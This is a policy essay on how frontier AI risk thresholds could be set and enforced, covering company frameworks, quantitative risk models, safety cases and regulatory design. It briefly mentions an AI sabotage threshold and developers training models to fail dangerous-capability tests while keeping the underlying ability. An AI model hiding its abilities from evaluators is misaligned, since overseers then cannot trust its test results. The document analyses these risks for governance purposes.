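The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, explained the difficulty of setting thresholds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A compute threshold is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, because better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computing power. A risk threshold, which directly limits the probability and severity of harm, is much closer to what the public cares about. Aviation regulators use risk thresholds, but they have long accident records and understand how aircraft fail.

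AI developers have almost no comparable record. Models may fail in ways nobody has seen, and the harm depends on how people use them and how society responds. The Forum also thinks companies should not decide alone how much risk is worth accepting for the benefits. It presents capability thresholds as a compromise, since they are easier to measure than risk and more closely connected to harm than compute is.

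The Forum's members benefit from this conclusion because it excuses them from setting the limits that would restrict them most. But people with less to gain have had the same problem. The independent experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice let companies choose their own risk tiers, and Stelling and colleagues scored even the best existing promises on risk analysis at only 39 percent.

### Freedom of action or missing science

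Companies may avoid numerical thresholds to keep their freedom of action, or because researchers cannot yet supply good numbers. In a sentence that METR quotes, Microsoft said it uses qualitative thresholds both because they "offer important flexibility" and because the understanding of AI risk is still at an early stage. Microsoft still emphasised flexibility and expected major revisions in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

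METR singled out xAI and Magic, a start-up developing coding models, for relying heavily on benchmarks. Magic's 2024 policy committed the company to introducing a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The best public model at the time scored just under 49 percent. Leading models passed 50 percent within months, and the score was soon of little use for telling which of them were dangerous.

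This supports the scientific explanation, because any number that a company writes into a policy may be out of date by the next revision. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2024 for no longer fixing its tests in advance. However, Magic's number didn't need to last, because it only marked when the company should start more careful testing. A benchmark that models pass too early still works for that purpose, though it leads to some unnecessary work. The fact that benchmarks go out of date quickly is therefore a stronger reason to avoid permanently defining danger by a test score than to avoid numerical triggers altogether.

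Saturation, where models score so highly that a test no longer separates them, causes more trouble when a company wants to show that a model is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The model had saturated most of the relevant automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could. Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

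Anthropic published the rewritten policy two weeks later. The current version has no entry-level threshold, and its threshold for AI research is much higher. A separate threshold for AI systems trusted enough to carry out serious sabotage covers some of the same danger. Anthropic's own records are consistent with a sceptic's view that the company moved the threshold as its models approached it, and also with the reply Anthropic could make, that it replaced a threshold nobody could locate.

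xAI's case is awkward for both explanations. If companies simply wanted freedom, xAI had no need to publish numbers at all. If the science were the only obstacle, it should have waited for better ones. A company may be quite happy to publish a number that it expects to pass, especially if it only "may" use it. This is close to what the nuclear industry did when it proposed indicators that most plants already met.

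The best evidence that companies want freedom comes from parts of the frameworks that need no new science, such as naming the person who has the final say over a release or promising an internal audit. Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The gap between the best promises and the typical company's was widest in governance, where good models from other industries are easiest to copy.

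Some of OpenAI's recent behaviour suggests that it is not determined to avoid measurement. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing companies' models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to help set shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI published its own figures even though they gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. But perplexity tracks how capable a model is, not how much harm it might do, and a shared measure doesn't constrain companies until someone attaches a limit to it.

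On balance, immature science probably explains most of the missing risk thresholds, while companies' wish for freedom explains much of the vagueness about who decides and what happens after a threshold is crossed. Competition contributes to both gaps. Anthropic said in 2026 that it would not bind itself to the strictest safeguards while its rivals were not bound by them, and better tests alone would not change that.

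### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The clearest test will come when a valid measure exists. Suppose several independent laboratories found, with nearly the same results, that a model's score on a biology test closely predicted how much it helped novices in supervised experiments. A company that had held back only because the science was missing should adopt a cut-off score within a revision or two of its policy. If it kept the phrase "significantly help" for years and offered new reasons for flexibility, a wish for freedom would better explain the vague wording. The company would need a way to disclose the cut-off without helping attackers, perhaps by giving the details only to a regulator.

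Researchers could also compare the dates of threshold revisions and model releases. If companies loosen thresholds mainly because they have learned something, the changes should follow new research. If they want room to release a product, the changes should come just before a model would reach the threshold, as Anthropic's change to its security standard did in May 2025. This comparison is difficult because a company often learns most about a threshold by testing a model that is close to it.

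Internal documents would better show why a company's published thresholds are vague. If a company uses exact cut-offs in private but publishes only adjectives, it can't attribute the vagueness to limits in the science, although it might still have security reasons. The scientific explanation becomes much more convincing if the company's staff argue over the same vague words that the public reads. Regulators with access to unredacted reports could check this for several companies at once.

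## How frontier AI risk thresholds could be specified

Setting a more precise AI safety threshold first requires deciding whether it should apply to compute, capabilities or risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared the three and concluded that they suit different purposes.

### Compute, capability and risk

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
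|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider check it? | Mostly, with the company's records | Partly, with access to the model and an agreed test | Hardly, because the answer depends on expert estimates |
| How closely does it track harm? | Loosely | Better, but it leaves out attackers and defences | Directly, if the estimate is right |
| How could a company game it? | Train more efficiently, or split up the computing it reports | Test the model half-heartedly, or remove only the knowledge in the test | Choose optimistic assumptions |

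*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that even compute has no standard measure. Suppose a company uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and another 0.2 × 10²⁶ to generate the training data. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the model only if generating the data counts. Legislators could settle this with a definition, but compute would still be only weakly linked to harm. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use it only to identify which models to examine more closely.

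A model's capabilities are a better guide to its dangers, but the same ability does more harm if many people want to misuse it or if society's defences are poor. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, want testers to put in as much effort as a real attacker would, since a company that wanted a low score could get one by giving its testers little time and poor tools.

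Risk thresholds are common in older industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

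Koessler and colleagues see two big advantages in stating risk directly. A company can measure different dangers in one unit, such as expected deaths, which makes it less likely to spend heavily on preventing one while neglecting another that is just as bad. A company that sets its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable.

The risk from frontier AI is hard to estimate with so little history to go on. Companies know what their models can do, but they know less than governments about who might misuse them. A company can also pick assumptions that produce the estimate it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

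Regulators have not agreed on how much risk is tolerable, either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the limits for an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The right figure also depends on which hazards it covers. American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new figure is more than three times as high but about as strict, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

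### From a tolerable risk to a test score

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds indirectly for now. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is tolerable, use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then base most decisions on tests for those capabilities. A risk model describes the steps between an AI system's capabilities and harm, ideally with a probability for each step.

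*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents such a model for one narrow danger, a lone attacker starting an epidemic. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of this would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent if AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers plan. The example below uses rounder, invented numbers that give a similar result.

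Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of such an epidemic, or one extra epidemic every 500 years on average. Uplift is the extra share of people who could make the virus with a model's help. The risk model is then

added yearly risk = graduates × uplift × share who try each year × share not stopped × share of attacks that spread

Say there are 20 million graduates, 1 in 20 million of those who could make the virus tries to each year, the authorities fail to stop half of them, and a fifth of the remaining attacks become epidemics:

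20,000,000 × uplift × 1/20,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 × uplift

An uplift of 2 percentage points therefore uses up the whole tolerance.

Measuring uplift directly is slow and expensive. If 1 percent of graduates succeed without AI, a trial needs about 765 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 3 percent. Developers would prefer a cheap test that predicts uplift. Suppose earlier trials found that models scoring up to 30 percent on a biology test give no uplift, and that every further 10 points adds 1 percentage point of uplift. A model scoring 50 percent would then give 2 percentage points, the most the threshold tolerates, so a company would need safeguards before releasing any model that scored higher.

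Changing one step at a time moves this trigger a long way:

| Change | Uplift that uses up the tolerance | Trigger score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 points | 50 |
| The regulator tolerates half as much risk | 1 point | 40 |
| Three times as many people try | 0.7 points | 37 |
| A third as many people try | 6 points | 90 |
| 40 percent of attacks spread, not 20 | 1 point | 40 |
| 10 percent of attacks spread | 4 points | 70 |
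| Every 10 points of score adds 2 points of uplift | 2 points | 40 |
| Every 10 points of score adds half a point of uplift | 2 points | 70 |

The real uncertainty is larger, because several steps could be wrong at once. Righetti's 1.0 percent estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.15 to 13 percent. If the added risk in the example were uncertain by the same factors, the trigger could be as low as 32, or it could exceed a perfect score. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed Righetti's work, and their median estimate was a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Scaling the example down to match would put the trigger at about 64.

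A cautious regulator might use the pessimistic end and require safeguards at 32, almost as soon as the test shows that a model helps at all. Companies would call that arbitrary, with some justification. Koessler and colleagues would use the risk estimate alongside expert judgement to inform the trigger, but not to determine it.

The trigger can still be very measurable once someone has chosen it. If the threshold is 50, two outsiders could agree that a model scored 55 and needs safeguards, even if they disagree about whether 50 was the right threshold. In biology, better evidence about where to set the threshold may come slowly. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research group, said that uncertain data and the unwritten skills of laboratory work make uplift hard to quantify.

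### The case for putting numbers on risk

The research group SaferAI makes the strongest case for quantitative thresholds. Its framework, by Campos and colleagues, pairs each danger score with a target for safeguards. In a hypothetical example, a model that scores 60 percent on a set of hacking exercises needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. Any two of the risk tolerance, the score and the safeguards determine the third. In the framework's biology example, a model that scores 70 gives 4 points of uplift and adds 0.4 percentage points of risk, so safeguards must prevent at least half of that added risk. At a score of 90, they must prevent two thirds. A company that can't meet the target must stop development until it can.

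Most of this work can happen before a company finishes training a model, when there is less pressure to meet a release date. Campos and colleagues admit that linking test scores to risk remains difficult.

Numbers also make mistaken predictions easier to identify. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that it is hard to disprove a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage. A prediction of a tenfold increase is clearly wrong if damage stays flat.

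SaferAI tried the method on nine kinds of cyberattack. In Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine security experts made estimates for each step of one attack, discussed their answers and revised them. A language model simulating several experts made estimates for all nine attacks. According to these estimates, existing AI increased the expected damage in seven of them. But on the attack that both groups assessed, the humans' estimate of the increase could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. One human expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the figure without AI.

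The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but think the numbers are worth publishing because experts can see which step they disagree about. That is a good reason to make companies publish their risk models, but a weaker reason to make a law depend on the results. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cautions that although experts find narrow questions easier to answer, some of this benefit may disappear when researchers combine the answers into one figure.

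*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends using Bayesian networks, which connect the probabilities of different steps and let analysts update them as evidence arrives, to produce testable thresholds. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They note that many companies now judge only how much risk a model adds to some baseline, such as a competitor's model. If each new model may add 0.2 percentage points of yearly risk to what already exists, five releases could raise the total by a full percentage point even though every company kept to its limit. They also found that companies often leave out safety margins and rarely say how they would add up several separate risks.

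### Principles that harden into rules

Perhaps regulators should wait to set numerical thresholds. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe and secure, and replacing them with specific rules as knowledge improves. Meanwhile, regulators and independent experts would closely oversee how companies apply the principles, and governments would urgently hire people who can provide this oversight. Some requirements, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, need no new science and could be rules from the start.

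This advice rests on several stated assumptions. Nobody understands the risks well, and they change quickly. Safety practices are immature, and developers are best placed to improve them, although their incentives differ from the public's. Regulators have limited expertise and information, but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Finally, developers can cope with the uncertainty. If some of these assumptions are wrong, more rules might be better from the start.

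The assumption about regulators is the most awkward, because an agency with too little expertise to write a good rule may also struggle to notice when a company interprets a principle too generously. Hiring experts is therefore essential. A government that adopted the principles but postponed the hiring would mostly be trusting companies to interpret them fairly.

Principles don't always become specific rules. Officials turned the flexible 1965 law on car exhaust into exact limits within a few years. But the "business necessity" test for hiring practices is still undefined after more than 50 years, and employers themselves supplied much of the practical meaning of civil rights law. A legislature could set a deadline for an agency to replace AI principles with specific rules or explain why it can't.

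### Safety cases in place of fixed tests

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes its four parts: the level of safety the system must achieve, an argument that the system achieves it, supporting evidence, and the conditions under which the argument holds. An independent reviewer checks the case before the company's board or a regulator decides. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

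Safety cases became popular in industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that companies were following design rules without thinking hard about safety. They suit a fast-changing technology because a developer can use new evidence without waiting for a regulator to revise a test. For current models, the developer might argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. For stronger ones, the developer would have to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities.

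A safety case is not very measurable, since two competent reviewers can disagree about whether its argument is convincing. Adding a number is of limited help. In a sample case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. In the biology example, a model would reach that limit if it enabled 20 more of the 20 million graduates to make the virus. No trial could detect such a small effect, so the developer would still have to rely on argument.

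Buhl and colleagues say that before decisions can rely heavily on safety cases, researchers need better methods for building them and new ways to show that highly capable models are safe, and companies and regulators need enough skilled reviewers. There is little direct evidence that safety cases work even in older industries, though most practitioners think they do. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit AI at all, because they can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of and may therefore create false confidence.

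### Who sets the number, and who measures

Carmakers fought the limits Congress wrote into law, while nuclear plant owners welcomed indicators their own trade association had proposed and most plants already passed. Letting AI companies set their own thresholds would therefore probably reduce resistance, partly because the thresholds would be easy to meet. But Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both think regulators should decide how much risk is tolerable.

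A regulator could set the tolerable risk and let each company propose its own trigger score. But in the biology example, a company could raise its trigger from 50 to 90 just by assuming that a third as many people would attempt an attack. The regulator would need to set that assumption itself, probably with help from the intelligence services. The EPA could turn a 90 percent cut in emissions into grams per mile by measuring car exhaust, but there is no agreed way to turn a tolerable risk into a test score.

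Firms also prefer to do the measuring themselves, but some large banks' own models understated their risks, and outsiders had to uncover Volkswagen's emissions cheating. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California's law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

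Independent testing will be harder for AI than for cars. Engineers can buy a car and attach an analyser to its tailpipe without the manufacturer's permission, but outside testers can't test an unreleased AI model unless the company gives them access. They may also need a version without the usual safeguards to find out what the model can do. A law that requires outside testing must therefore specify how much access and time the testers get, or a reluctant company could delay the tests.

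### Whether to publish the test

Banks sued because the test they faced was secret. When carmakers could see their test in advance, they tuned their engines to it. AI companies would have the same reasons to want their test published, and regulators would have an additional reason to refuse.

A company wants its model to score low on a test of dangerous abilities. If it knew the questions, it could train the model to fail them while leaving most of the underlying ability intact. Ziosi and colleagues report that current methods for removing knowledge from a model often only suppress it, and that determined users can bring it back. Attackers could also learn from a published biology test which skills matter most.

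As a compromise, a regulator could publish the method, the scoring, the trigger and some old questions, but keep the current questions secret. Companies would then know what the regulator measures and which score requires safeguards. The largest American banks now know more than that about their stress test, but they respond to it by adjusting a portfolio of loans, whereas an AI company could hide an ability that someone could later recover.

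### Safe harbours and powers below the threshold

Companies might accept a numerical risk threshold more readily if meeting it protected them from lawsuits. The evidence from other industries is mixed. Many small banks chose a simple capital ratio that spared them from more complicated rules, but employers kept opposing the federal ergonomics rule after OSHA added something close to a safe harbour. Firms seem to value a safe harbour mainly when it saves them work or replaces a duty they already have.

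The danger with AI is that the test misses something, as the indicators did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. AI tests probably have more gaps than nuclear indicators, because researchers have had much less time to learn how models fail. If a company passes the test, a narrower safe harbour could protect it from fines for past conduct but still let the regulator order it to stop when new evidence appears.

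Companies would probably resist that power. Banks campaigned against the Fed's power to reject a bank's plan even after the bank had passed the numerical test, and Anthropic's draft bill limited the government to acting in a short list of emergencies. But regulators caught Volkswagen under the broad ban on defeat devices after its cars had passed the official emissions test. The case for a similar power over AI is stronger, because AI tests are less reliable and some of the harms would be irreversible.

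Legislators could make the power less threatening by requiring written reasons, a time limit and a quick court review. The consequences of exceeding a risk threshold could also be milder. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more thorough tests, before it can go ahead.

### How to change the number

The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became outdated, and AI tests go out of date much faster than mortgage models. A fixed score written into law could therefore be useless within a year or two.

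The proposal by Koessler and colleagues offers a way to avoid this problem. A legislature could write the tolerable risk into law and let an agency revise the trigger score every year using a published procedure. In the biology example, better information about attackers or a harder test would change the score without reopening the political argument about how much risk to accept.

Companies would object that a change in the trigger score might require safeguards for a model they had planned to release without them. Advance notice would help. Carmakers can get several years' notice, but an AI company may release several models in that time. The agency would also face the problem Barr described for stress tests, since companies have reason to report only evidence that the trigger is too strict. A duty to disclose all relevant test results would reduce this bias.

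### Should designers care about resistance?

Industry resistance matters in practice because a threshold that never becomes law protects nobody. Congress repealed the ergonomics rule before employers had to follow most of it, and the car limits of 1970 took effect years late. Companies can also be right to object, as carmakers were about the accuracy of portable analysers and banks were about the leverage ratio. If AI developers know their models best, as Schuett and colleagues assume, regulators should expect to learn something from the developers' objections.

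Complaints about timing may also be fair. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi helped write describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

Firms in most of these industries cared at least as much about cost and control as about measurability. A legislator who made an AI threshold vaguer to placate companies might gain little, because most of the industry also fought the "reasonable care" duty in SB 1047. Outsiders would also lose the ability to check whether companies complied. Strong opposition may only mean that a rule would force companies to change, and the people whom a catastrophe would hurt have no comparable lobby. Designers who weaken a proposal because they expect a fight give companies a concession they haven't had to ask for.

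It therefore seems sensible for regulators to take objections about measurement and timing seriously, but to give much less weight to a company's view of how much risk the public should bear. Regulators can't always tell which kind of objection a company is making, but they could ask any company that calls a threshold unworkable to propose another that would keep the risk as low. General Motors' offer in 1973 came with a demand for easier certification, so regulators should ask the company to propose the test as well as the limit.
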